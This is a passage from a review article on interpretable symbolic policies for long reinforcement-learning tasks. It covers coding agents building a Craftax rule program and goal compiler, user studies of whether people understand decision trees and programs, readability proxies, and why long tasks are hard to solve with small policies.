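Some edits helped once but not when the program used them repeatedly. A lighting trip might do little harm the first time but a lot over 20 trips. Of 15 edits that looked good after a single use, nine had a smaller benefit or did harm when the program could use them whenever they applied. Gallego therefore had the agents test an edit by using it once from a saved game, using it repeatedly from a saved game, and playing complete games with it on new worlds.

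### Was it the feedback or the extra work?

The later stages used much more computation. The coding agents produced about 0.74 million tokens of output, including reasoning, in the first ten rounds, 1.34 million in round 11 alone, and 11.8 million in total. The programs might have improved simply because the agents spent longer on them, so Gallego ran three controls.

In the first, an agent started from the program that had got stuck and had the same budget as round 11, but Gallego told it only to reach the last floor more often. In fewer than 75,000 tokens, the agent thought of measuring each floor separately, without being told to. But its program reached floor 8 in only 1.46 per cent of games, compared with 4.74 per cent in the main run.

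The second control repeated round 15 without the instructions about goals. The agent kept dividing the work by floor and reached 21.78 per cent, compared with 28.08 per cent with them. The round started from 15.09 per cent, so about half of its improvement may have come from extra work alone.

In the third, an agent received the full method and the test software but no starting program. It used 737,000 tokens, about as many as the first ten rounds of the main run, and its program never reached floor 8. The agent tried 31 edits but could not adopt any of them, because it had no arrivals to compare. Detailed feedback about the end of a game is useless until some games get that far. However, the main run's arrival rate was only 0.29 per cent after about as many tokens, and a longer run from scratch might have recovered.

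The main experiment and each control were run only once. Gallego also decided when to change the feedback and which ideas to introduce, after looking at what was going wrong. The experiment therefore shows what coding agents achieved under one person's direction. Nobody has repeated the whole process to see how often it reaches 50 per cent.

### Beating the boss

The program that reached the graveyard in 50.49 per cent of games defeated the Necromancer in only 8.94 per cent. Some of the changes that increased arrivals had reduced wins. When the agents repaired the predictions and added the safety filter, arrivals rose by six percentage points, but wins fell from 5.71 to 3.27 per cent.

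Gallego therefore ran another series of revisions with winning as the objective. The edits applied only on floor 8, so the agents could test them on games saved on arrival there. The new version lights up the area when its search for the boss stalls, finds a better position to shoot from, and prepares potions when it is safe. It reached floor 8 in the same 1,034 of 2,048 worlds as before, but won 581 games instead of 183. That is 28.37 per cent of all games and 56 per cent of those that reached that floor.

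### Separating the strategy from the machinery

By this point the program was a large piece of C code that mixed general knowledge of the game with a strategy for reaching floor 8. Coding agents translated it into C++ to make it faster, then split it into two parts. The *machine* contains what a player needs for any objective: maps, predictions, and routines for finding a path or crafting a tool. The *rule program* contains the strategy.

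The rule program is a rule list, in which the first rule that applies determines the action. It has 149 rules and 152 helper definitions. Rules for survival and combat come first, and rules for making progress come later, much as urgent strategies interrupt others in AutoAscend. Rules can read the machine's memory and call its routines. Almost all the code that refers to a particular floor is now in the rule program. The rest is still in the machine and is mostly facts about the game, such as which floors are lit.

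The split didn't change how the policy plays. Gallego compared the old and new versions on 320 worlds, and they chose the same action at every one of 15.6 million decisions. A compiled version of the rule program takes about 9.5 millionths of a second per decision, so it can choose all the actions in a 100,000-step game in about one second.

The rules are interpretable by design in the sense that they themselves choose the actions. An engineer who wants the player to carry more food before going down to floor 7 can look for the food threshold in the rule program. But 149 rules is a lot to keep in mind, and many depend on helper definitions and machine code that a reader must also understand or trust. Gallego did not test whether people can follow the program, predict what it will do or correct its mistakes.

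### A compiler for new goals

The reason for the split was to reuse the program for other tasks. Gallego defined a small language in which a task is a list of two to eight stages, each of which is to reach a floor or to collect some resources. For example:

1. Reach floor 1.
2. Return to floor 0.
3. Collect six pieces of coal, and from then on always keep at least two.
4. Reach floor 2.

Coding agents could write a new rule program for every such task. Instead, Gallego had them write a *goal compiler*, a Python program that turns any task in the language into a rule program. It works like this:

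1. A fixed translator converts the task into tables. In the example, the list of floors is 1, 0, −1, 2, where −1 marks the stage for collecting resources. The coal to collect is 0, 0, 6, 0, and the coal to keep is 0, 0, 2, 0.
2. The part that the coding agent wrote reads the tables and produces a new control rule with its helper definitions. One instruction it produced for the example amounts to "if the target floor is above this one, travel up". It also decides how much equipment the player should make first.
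3. The compiler inserts the rule into the original rule program, below the rules for survival, and turns off the old strategy of heading for floor 8.

A separate filter blocks any action that would use up resources the task requires the agent to keep. No language model is used once the compiler is finished.

Five coding agents, all using GPT-6.1 Sol, each wrote a compiler independently. They could practise on only 16 tasks of two to four stages, and each could test at most three versions. Gallego then tried the five compilers on 48 new tasks, with 32 worlds per task and a limit of 50,000 steps. The table compares their average success with that of a *guarded control*, the original rule program with the resource filter but nothing to make it pursue the task.

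| Stages in the task | Guarded control | Goal compilers |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 | 57.0% | 74.9% |
| 5–6 | 34.2% | 71.8% |
| 7–8 | 17.4% | 67.2% |
| All tasks | 36.2% | 71.3% |

The guarded control is easy to beat because it completes a task only when its usual route to the bottom happens to pass through the right stages. A better comparison is a simple hand-written controller that pursues the stages in order, which completed only 36.9 per cent of tasks. During development, Gallego noticed that the resources a task requires the player to keep are often the ones needed to make tools, so the compilers' rules collect extra.

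The five compilers performed almost equally well, with success rates between 70.7 and 72.1 per cent, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky attempt. The success rate also fell surprisingly little on longer tasks, from 75 per cent on tasks of about three stages to 67 per cent on tasks of seven or eight. If every stage were equally risky, it would have fallen to just under 50 per cent. Perhaps most of the danger lies in the first visit to each floor, and later stages often return to floors the player is already equipped for.

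For 12 of the tasks, Gallego also had a coding agent write a task-specific rule. These rules succeeded 65.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for the compilers, which had never been adjusted to the tasks. Developing a compiler takes as many practice episodes as developing eight of these rules, so the compiler needs fewer episodes in total when there are nine or more tasks, provided that the machine and the original rule program already exist.

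These tasks are much easier than the game itself. They use only floors 0 to 3 and four common resources, and the language can't express goals such as "defeat the boss" or "reach floor 4 without fighting". The machine also works only for Craftax. To apply the method to NetHack, the coding agents would have to build a new machine from scratch, starting with a program that can reach the last level at least occasionally.

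## Whether people can understand these policies

Researchers usually call a policy interpretable because of its form, without checking whether people can follow it. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers that described rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when, as interpretable or transparent. None had tested that claim on anyone but the authors. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) make the same complaint about policies written as programs, which researchers tend to print and then declare interpretable. They point out that a neural network is also a program, in a language whose commands add layers and nodes, so being a program doesn't by itself make a policy interpretable.

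The studies that do involve people measure different abilities. BASIL's one-rule policy for cart-pole, which looks only at the pole's angle and tipping speed, shows how much these can differ in difficulty. Anyone can predict a single action from the rule. Predicting an episode is harder, because whether the cart drifts off the track within 5,000 steps depends on physics that the rule doesn't contain. To find the fault, a reader has to notice that the rule ignores the cart's position. Correcting it is harder still, because the obvious edit, pushing left whenever the cart is too far right, tips the pole to the right, and the cart then has to move even further right to catch it.

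### Predicting one action

Silva and colleagues gave 15 people an online questionnaire about three cart-pole policies: a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network. For each policy, the participants worked out which action it would take in five states, then rated how interpretable and usable the policy was. They rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished the questions about them significantly faster.

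The researchers had made the network much simpler than a real one so that the sums would be less frustrating. They removed its activation functions (the non-linear steps between layers) and replaced each weight with one of two values. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it, so the comparison probably understates the difference between trees and ordinary networks. But the main results are ratings and times, which don't measure how often participants answered correctly.

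In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), participants predicted an agent's actions better from a decision tree than from either of two written descriptions, yet they preferred to use the text. They rated programs as the hardest to use. Participants with little computing experience, however, predicted better from one of the written descriptions than from the tree or the program. These results suggest that people's preferences are a poor guide to what they understand, and that the best format depends on the reader.

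In *ReShap*, 50 people answered four questions about a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man. The tree doesn't test anything like the distance to a ghost. Its inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network calculates from the screen, and nobody knows what they stand for. The second question gives feature 2 as 6,187.5, feature 4 as 765.0 and feature 12 as 6,892.5. An earlier version of the study, by Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, had 30 participants and describes a tree that answers it:

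1. Feature 12 is at most 14,173.3, so go left.
2. Feature 4 is at most 2,304.7, so go left.
3. Feature 2 is at most 6,694.6, so go left and take action 7.

Someone can get this right by comparing numbers, without learning anything about how the agent plays Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers acknowledge that the features have lost their meaning.

The tree printed in the newer paper, *ReShap*, starts by testing feature 13, which the questions don't give, so nobody could use that tree to answer them. Participants were probably reading the older tree. The printed tree is cut to three levels of tests, but the reported return is for the full tree. The paper presents people's answers only as charts, and the participants had no other kind of policy to compare. The paper's conclusion that the method preserves "human comprehensibility and trust" is stronger than this evidence supports.

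### Predicting a whole episode

The closest test of this ability used rules for planning rather than a learned policy. Siu and colleagues showed 62 people a grid version of capture the flag. For each question, participants saw a starting position and a set of rules, and judged whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. To win, the blue team had to reach the flag and bring it home without running into red players, who never moved. Participants could answer that the rules guaranteed a win, that no plan could satisfy the rules, or that a plan could satisfy them and still lose.

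The participants got 45 per cent of the answers right on average, although they earned money for each correct one. Half of the rule sets guaranteed a win, so a person who always answered that a win was guaranteed would have scored about 50 per cent.

Most of the errors were dangerous ones, in which people thought the rules guaranteed a win when they allowed a loss. People were wrong more often than right about rules that allowed a loss, but mostly right about rules that guaranteed a win. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. People familiar with formal methods were more accurate but particularly overconfident. Whether the rules were shown as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree made no significant difference.

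This is the clearest evidence that people can misjudge rules they can read. It may overstate the problem for policies, because a set of rules can permit many plans, while a policy usually settles on one action in each state. It may also understate the problem, because the game was small and its opponents stood still, while a policy for Craftax has to deal with moving enemies and a new world in every game.

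A reader can also understand each agent's policy correctly and still misunderstand how the team behaves. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people answered six questions about how a team of agents behaved. They averaged 3.1 correct answers from side-by-side graphs of each agent's policy and 4.25 from a summary designed to show cooperation. The graphs highlighted the most likely sequence of tasks for each agent separately, but together these may not be the team's most likely behavior. A person who reads a large program one module at a time could make a similar mistake.

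Nobody appears to have tested whether people can predict what a symbolic policy will do over thousands of steps.

### Finding faults and correcting them

By reading a policy, researchers found that their Pong agent had learned a shortcut, following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. This was a real fault, but the researchers had built the agent themselves, and nobody knows how many other faults they missed.

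*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) uses a better design, in which the researchers plant the fault themselves and so can score every participant's answer. A simulated car drives normally until a trigger occurs, such as being in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and then tries to hit other cars. Participants have to identify the trigger, but they look for it in videos of the agent rather than in a policy they can read.

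There is more evidence about editing. In the LEAPS experiments, the three programmers improved Karel programs by editing them, but the tasks took fewer than 500 steps. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger study, in which 50 people each played repeated rounds of Overcooked with an AI teammate. In this game, two players share a kitchen and deliver as many soups as they can in a fixed time. In one version of the study, participants could view and change the teammate's decision tree after a round.

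People did better when they could edit their teammate's decision tree than when they couldn't. Neural teammates, which nobody could read, still did better overall because they were easier to train, and people's edits didn't make up for the tree's weaker starting policy. None of the learned teammates matched a simple hand-written strategy for working together.

Paleja and colleagues had also made the trees unusually easy to edit. The tests were yes-or-no questions about things like what each player was holding. The actions were whole jobs such as "get an onion", and a path-finding algorithm handled the walking. The researchers removed branches that could never apply. An edit therefore changed what the teammate was trying to do, not how it moved, and its effect was visible in the next round. In a game of 100,000 steps, the harm from a bad edit to the opening might not show for hours.

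In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people played Overcooked with a tree-based teammate, and the version that predicted its partner's behaviour had the highest average reward on all five layouts. This shows that it was a good teammate, but a high reward alone is not evidence that people understood its policy, because they can play well with a partner whose rules they have never read.

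### Measuring readability without people

User studies are expensive, so many researchers count features of the policy instead. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) counts the leaves of decision trees. It finds that some leaves can be pruned with no immediate loss of reward, but concludes that only user studies can confirm whether pruning helps people understand the trees.

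Kohler and colleagues object to counting nodes and instead use computing time and program size as proxies for interpretability. They first had to rewrite every policy in plain Python, a step they call *unfolding*, because ready-made library functions hid most of the computation. Without unfolding, policies of the same type got almost the same score however many parameters they had.

They applied the proxies to eight classic control tasks, four simulated robots and four Atari games with object-centric states. No type of policy offered the best compromise between return and readability on all of them. They also trained a statistical model to predict the readability of the good policies from each task's properties. When readability was measured by computing time, the number of state variables accounted for 81 per cent of the model's predictive importance and episode length for 11 per cent. When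 it was measured by policy size, the figures were 36 and 9 per cent. On this evidence, a large number of state variables is a bigger obstacle to readable policies than long episodes. But few, if any, of the 16 tasks require decisions whose rewards come thousands of steps later, so the result may not hold for games like NetHack.

Kohler and colleagues support the proxies by noting that trees rank ahead of networks on computing time, which agrees with earlier user studies in which people found trees easier to understand than equations. Those studies tested classifiers, which make one decision at a time, so they can't confirm that the proxies work for long episodes.

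Loops are another difficulty because the number of repetitions can depend on the state, so the unfolded program can change size from one step to the next. The three-line Karel program for marking four corners would unfold into hundreds of actions on a large grid, but a reader would still have only three lines to read. The proxies therefore suit trees and formulas much better than the programs that coding agents write.

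### Explaining a program to another model

Bashir and colleagues replace the human reader with a language model. Their score, LINT, measures how well a program survives translation into ordinary English and back:

1. One copy of the model receives the program and explains it in plain language, without going through it line by line.
2. A second copy checks the explanation for programming jargon. If it finds any, the first copy has to write a new one.
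3. A third copy receives only the explanation and a description of the programming language, and tries to rebuild the program. It gets five attempts, and the best one counts.
4. The researchers run both programs and measure how similarly they behave, for example how often they choose the same action.

They tested this with GPT-4 on programs for MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which players gather resources, build an army and fight. To make some programs harder to read, they added lines that had no effect on play. The table shows how often the original and rebuilt programs chose the same action.

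| Programs | Original | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by automatic search | 0.945 (none added) | 0.866 (10 added) | 0.732 (23 added) |
| Written by people | 0.98 (none added) | 0.92 (38 added) | 0.85 (71 added) |

These scores are inflated because most actions in MicroRTS involve workers gathering resources, and even quite different strategies agree on those. A program picked at random from the same automatic search matched the original 73 per cent of the time, so with 23 useless lines, the rebuilt programs were no closer to the originals than a random choice. This is worrying because learned policies often contain such lines. BASIL's rule lists and the Karel programs from LEAPS both had parts that did nothing, and removing them might help readers a good deal.

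The explanations contained useful information. When the model wrote a MicroRTS program from an explanation, its program got the same result as the original (win, draw or loss) in 84 per cent of matches, compared with 42 per cent when the model was asked to write a good program without an explanation.

A rebuilt program can score highly even when it reflects a misunderstanding of the original. In one example, the original gave top priority to training workers, but the rebuilt program did not. The two behaved identically in the test matches because the player couldn't afford or build anything else early in the game, but they might have behaved differently in other situations.

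Bashir and colleagues regard user studies as the gold standard and warn that a language model may know more about strategy games than the people who need to read the program. This gap has surely widened since 2023. A current model might rebuild a program of several thousand lines from a long description, but that would be very weak evidence that a person could understand the program.

### A 3-node tree, a 769-node tree and a 149-rule program

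Researchers agree that people can understand VIPER's cart-pole tree, which has one test and two leaves, but disagree about larger policies like its 769-node tree for Pong and the 149-rule program for Craftax.

One view is that policies of this size are not interpretable, because nobody can hold them in mind. In their workshop announcement, Kohler and colleagues write that trees with many nodes are hard for people to understand, and Paleja and colleagues limited the size of their trees for the same reason. Both of the larger policies clearly fail Lipton's standard of simulatability, which requires that a person be able to take in the whole model at once.

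The opposing view is that people already work with software far larger than they can remember. Programmers search for the relevant part, rely on function names and run tests. Bashir and colleagues set a standard closer to this view, since they assume the reader has the documentation and enough time. A policy would be readable by this standard if a competent person could find and understand any part of it when needed.

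Which of the two larger policies is more readable depends on what the reader wants to do. The Pong tree is much easier for predicting a single action. A reader follows at most 16 tests, which takes under three minutes at ten seconds each. The Craftax program takes the first rule that applies, so a reader may have to check all 149, which would take about 25 minutes at the same speed, not counting the 152 helper definitions or the contents of the program's memory.

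The Craftax program is easier to edit than the Pong tree. An engineer can find the program's food threshold by searching for the word "food". There is no similar search for making the Pong paddle wait nearer the middle of the screen, because that behaviour is spread over many of the tree's 385 leaves. Counting nodes or rules does not measure this difference.

The comparison with software is therefore fair for finding and changing parts of a program, but weaker for predicting how the whole program will behave. Programmers seldom trust an edit just because it reads well. In the Craftax experiments, the coding agents could read all of the code but still needed thousands of test games to tell which of their edits helped.

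Neither side has tested its view of these two policies on people, though that would not be hard. Researchers could change one threshold in the Craftax program, give programmers an hour with the code, and count how many find the change. If half of them could also run the game, comparing the two groups would show how much programmers learn from reading alone.

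## Why long tasks are hard for symbolic policies

A short policy can sometimes solve a long task. For example, three lines of code are enough for Karel to mark the corners of a grid of any size. When researchers fail to find a readable policy for a long task, there are three likely causes. There may be no small policy that performs well. A good small policy may exist, but among so many candidates that no search finds it. Or the policy may have to refer to things, such as enemies or staircases, that nobody has picked out of the raw observations.

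### Does a small policy exist?

Computing the best policy of a given size shows how well a policy of that size can do. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) does this for decision trees of depth three, which have up to seven tests and eight leaves. Its method, OMDT, describes the task and the tree together as an integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. A standard solver then searches for the best solution.

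For every state s and action a, there is an unknown x(s, a), which stands for how often the agent takes that action in that state, with later steps counting for less. The solver maximises

the sum of x(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions

where r(s, a) is the average reward for the action. The solution has to meet three conditions:

1. The agent leaves each state as often as it starts there or arrives there, allowing for the discount.
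2. Each node of the tree tests one feature against one threshold, and each leaf holds one action.
3. x(s, a) is zero unless the tree chooses action a in state s.

With only condition 1, the solver would find the best policy of any size. Conditions 2 and 3 restrict it to small trees. The solver keeps track of the best tree so far and of an upper limit on what any tree of this size could score. When the best tree's score reaches that limit, the solver has proved that no better tree of this size exists.

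Vos and Verwer compared OMDT with VIPER trees of the same depth on 13 tasks with between 16 and 2,424 states. The table shows six of them. A score of 0 matches random play, and 1 matches the best policy of any size. Each run had a two-hour limit.

| Task | States | VIPER | OMDT | Did the solver prove its tree optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | Yes |
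| Frozen lake, 8 × 8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | No |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 | No |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | No |

OMDT's small trees scored at least 0.92 in eight of the 13 tasks. In a navigation task with 125 states, a tree with seven tests did as well as a 68-test tree that copied the optimal policy exactly.

On the larger frozen lake, where the agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into holes, VIPER did badly because it used some of its few leaves to imitate its teacher on the right-hand side of the lake. The teacher often went there, but the agent following the small tree never did, and the tree had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left.

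The low OMDT scores are harder to interpret because they all come from tasks where the solver ran out of time. It proved its tree optimal in seven of the thirteen tasks, and all seven trees scored at least 0.95. In the other six, a better tree of the same size may exist, and in tic-tac-toe VIPER found one. The experiments therefore show that good small policies are common in small tasks, but they don't identify any task that lacks one.

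OMDT can't be used to answer the question for long games because it requires a complete list of the states and the probabilities of moving between them. Even tic-tac-toe takes 218,175 constraints, and Craftax and NetHack have far too many states to list.

### Policies that need a memory

These trees receive the complete state. If part of the state is hidden, there may be no good policy without memory, however large the policy is. Suppose a printer is in the middle of a corridor, and a robot starts to the left or right of it. The robot can detect a wall or the printer only from the next square, so all the other squares look the same.

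A fixed rule without memory has to choose the same direction on all the squares that look the same. If it chooses right, a robot that starts to the right of the printer walks away from it. Even if the rule turns the robot back at the wall, the next square looks like all the others, so the robot turns right again. It never arrives, so the average number of steps is infinite. Kaelbling (1996) describes a similar robot with the same result. A robot that picked directions at random would reach the printer eventually, but one that remembers which way it is going can just reverse when it reaches a wall.

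Long games require a policy to remember many such facts, such as the time of the last prayer in NetHack or the effect of each potion in Craftax. Memory greatly increases the number of possible policies. Take a task with ten possible observations and four actions. A memoryless policy picks one action for each observation, so there are 4¹⁰ such policies, or about a million. With one bit of memory, there are 20 combinations of observation and memory. For each one, the policy picks an action and the next value of the bit, which gives 8²⁰ policies, or about 10¹⁸. With two bits, there are 16⁴⁰, or about 10⁴⁸.

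Complexity theory suggests that no method, even one that avoids searching through every policy, will work quickly on every task. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2011) lists known results for different kinds of policy. Littman showed in 1994 that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard. Finding the best deterministic policy of a limited size is also NP-hard, even when the agent observes everything.

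Vlassis and colleagues show that allowing random choices doesn't make the problem easy. They consider an agent that observes and remembers nothing and draws every action from the same fixed probabilities. They prove that finding the best probabilities is NP-hard by turning a well-known hard puzzle into a task for this agent. The puzzle is to find the largest group of points in a network with no two linked. In the task, each action moves the agent to one of the points, and the agent receives a penalty if it moves along a link or stays where it is.

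The agent does best by spreading its moves evenly over the largest unlinked group. If that group has three points, the agent is penalized only when it picks the same point twice in a row, which happens a third of the time. The lowest possible penalty therefore gives the size of the group, so a quick method for finding the best policy would also solve the puzzle quickly.

The problem gets even harder with unlimited memory. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results for an agent that has to reach a goal. No algorithm can decide, for every such task, whether some policy reaches the goal with at least a given probability. If the policy may use only a fixed amount of memory, an algorithm can decide this, but the problem is still NP-hard. *My Brain is Full* (2013) explains that a policy with k memory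 states is equivalent to a memoryless policy for a larger task whose state includes the memory. Finding the best state machine of a given size is also NP-hard, according to *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (2013).

These are worst cases, and a particular game may be much easier. They also apply to neural policies, which have to learn what to remember when their memory is limited. Hidden information therefore helps explain why long games are hard, but not why gradient training could produce networks for tasks where researchers struggled to learn programs.

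### Ten choices per token

If a program is a string of tokens with ten choices for each token, there are 10⁴⁵ possible strings of 45 tokens, about the length limit for LEAPS's Karel programs, and 10¹²⁰ strings of 120 tokens. Most of these strings aren't valid programs. But even if the grammar leaves only three choices per token on average, there are about 3 × 10²¹ programs of 45 tokens, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 90 million years.

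Practical searches therefore have to ignore almost all possible programs. The sketch for the race car banned most of them, while a language model makes most of them very unlikely. If a model left an average of 1.1 plausible choices per token, there would be only about 93,000 plausible programs of 120 tokens. This narrowing is probably a large part of why coding agents can write much longer programs than earlier methods could.

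A neural network also has an enormous number of possible settings, so the number of candidates can't be the whole explanation. Gradient training can improve a network a little at a time, whereas code, like a tree with hard tests, usually has no gradient to show which change would help. In the Karel program for marking corners, the second line is "while the front is clear, move". Changing "while" to "if" makes Karel move one square instead of crossing the whole grid. It then puts all four markers near its starting point, and only one of them is in a corner. No program is halfway between the two versions, so the bad one can't be turned into the good one gradually.

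The search therefore has to compare the returns of whole programs, and it can't rank them if none ever reaches the reward.

When successes are rare, improvements are hard to detect. In Craftax, a player has to survive every floor in turn, so the chances of surviving each floor multiply. The early program reached the last floor in 0.29 per cent of games. In a test of 100 games, it would have a 75 per cent chance of never reaching that floor, and a version that reached it twice as often would still have a 56 per cent chance of never doing so. A test would need roughly 8,000 games with each version to have a good chance of detecting the improvement.

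Most remedies, such as neural teachers and saved games, provide feedback before the final reward. Gallego's test software could also give the player free armour or full supplies at a saved point. If the free armour hardly improved the player's chances, there was little reason to write code for getting better armour.

Source code can sometimes replace the reward as a guide. BabyAI is a set of tasks in which an agent follows written instructions, such as going to a red ball or unlocking a door. Zhang and colleagues gave a coding agent the simulator's source code, but no recorded examples or chance to practise. Its programs succeeded in every test episode on all six tasks. The best of six learning methods, trained on the full set of recordings, averaged 65 per cent.

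### Choosing and learning the symbols

The right symbols can make a policy for a very long task extremely short. Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies From Examples*, study *general policies*, each of which solves a whole family of planning problems. In one family, a gripper has to remove all the blocks stacked on a target block. If n is the number of blocks above the target, two rules are enough:

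1. If the gripper is empty and n is above zero, pick up a block from above the target.
2. If the gripper is holding a block, put it down somewhere that leaves n unchanged.

Each block takes two actions, so uncovering a target beneath 5,000 blocks takes 10,000 actions but needs only the same two rules. Proving that the policy finishes is also easy, because rule 1 lowers n and neither rule raises it. If rule 2 allowed n to change, the gripper could keep picking up a block and putting it back forever.

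The policy is this short because it can use n. Bonet and Geffner's method builds such features automatically by combining basic facts, such as which block is on which, up to a chosen level of complexity. It then has to pick a few useful features from a large pool. Earlier symbolic methods could handle only a few hundred features and states, because they chose the features and the good moves together, as a single large logic problem. The new method separates these choices:

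1. A planner solves some example problems, and the moves in its solutions count as good.
2. A greedy algorithm picks simple features until every good move changes at least one of them and every known bad move differs from all the good ones. It accepts only features that give rules guaranteed to finish.
3. The method tries the resulting rules on the training problems. If they don't cover a state, the planner supplies a good move for it. If they lead to a dead end, the last move counts as bad. The algorithm then picks features again.

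This approach works with millions of states and hundreds of thousands of features, but it may now fail to find a good policy even when one exists. A larger pool of features also means more combinations to consider. There are about 4.5 million ways to choose three features from 300, and about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ from 300,000. A person still has to supply the basic facts.

A robot also needs a way to convert what it senses into those facts, much as object extractors do for Atari games. *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) presents BISON, a system for simulated robots that starts with a function for this conversion, which turns positions into facts such as "the robot is holding x". BISON also starts with a vocabulary and a description of what each abstract action requires and changes. It learns symbolic rules for choosing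 abstract actions and trains a small neural network to carry out those actions.

BISON finds the rules by working backwards through demonstrations. In one demonstration, for example, a robot might put a cup on a shelf. To place the cup, the robot must be holding it and be at the shelf, so these become the conditions for "place". Just before that, the robot was holding the cup somewhere else, so the rule for that situation is to move to the shelf. After reaching the start, BISON replaces the cup and the shelf with variables, so the rules apply to any object and any place.

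Chen and colleagues trained BISON on demonstrations with three objects and tested it with one to ten objects in eight simulated environments. It succeeded in 79 per cent of episodes on average, ranging from 54 to 99 per cent across environments. Episodes with ten objects could last up to 20,480 steps. Without the motor network, the rules could solve problems with 10,000 objects in under a minute. Many failures happened when the motor network drifted into situations that the demonstrations didn't cover. The rules therefore handle long tasks much better than the network, which is also the part that people can't read.

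Lorang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting*, try to learn the vocabulary as well, from as few as five demonstrations of skills. People label each skill and judge whether two pictures show the same situation. A solver then searches for the simplest set of facts and actions that would produce the same connections between situations. It assumes the record of these connections is complete and correct. The facts it produces presumably lack meaningful names, so a reader would have to work out what they stand for.

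Coding agents may also be able to do some of this work. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026), coding agents write game-playing programs that build their own descriptions of the scene from screenshots. The Craftax program instead received its symbols from the game.

### The main obstacle in each case

The table compares the nine cases, and its last column gives the main obstacle to a readable policy in each. Choosing the main obstacle is partly a matter of judgement. For VIPER it is probably existence, because of half-cheetah's smooth movements, though that is a limit of trees rather than of readable policies in general.

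In NetHack, the difficulty is search, since people had already written competent programs by hand. Sokoban is a special case because the goal there was to find readable concepts inside a network rather than to find a symbolic policy.

| Case | Task length | Policy and size | Who supplied the symbols | Source of feedback | What stayed opaque | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | 200–250 steps in cart-pole and toy Pong | Trees of 3 to 9,757 nodes | People, by choosing the state variables | Neural teacher | How the tests in a large tree work together | Existence |
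| Formulas and rule lists | Up to 500 steps in cart-pole | A few terms, or one to five rules | People, by choosing the state variables | Returns in a simulator or learned world model | The purpose of some terms and memory variables | Existence, when velocities were hidden |
| Race car | At least one lap | Two short programs with a single "if" | People, by choosing the sensors and the sketch | Neural teacher, then returns | Very little | Search |
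| Karel | Under 500 steps at first, later over 3,000 | Programs of up to 44 tokens; POMP combines three to five with a network | Designers of Karel's language | Returns | POMP's switching network | Search |
| Atari games | Varies by game | For Seaquest, 4 rules over skills or 16 over movements | People, through object extractors and hand-written relations | Game rewards and extra rewards | Neural skills | Symbols |
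| Sokoban | Up to 120 steps | Neural network with 96 channels | Researchers, after training | Game rewards | 21 channels and some changes of plan | Symbols |
| NetHack | Tens or hundreds of thousands of steps to win | Hand-written programs, often thousands of lines | Programmers, from players' knowledge | Test games | Nothing hidden, but too long to read in full | Search |
| Coding agents | Up to 2,000 steps | From a few rules to 48,000 stored states | Simulators' observations and source code | Test episodes, source code or recordings | Controllers built from stored data | Search, mainly in walking tasks |
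| Craftax | Up to 100,000 steps | 149 rules and 152 helpers, plus the machine code they call | The game, then coding agents | Whole games, single floors, saved games and checks on predictions | How the rules and the machine interact over a whole game | Search |
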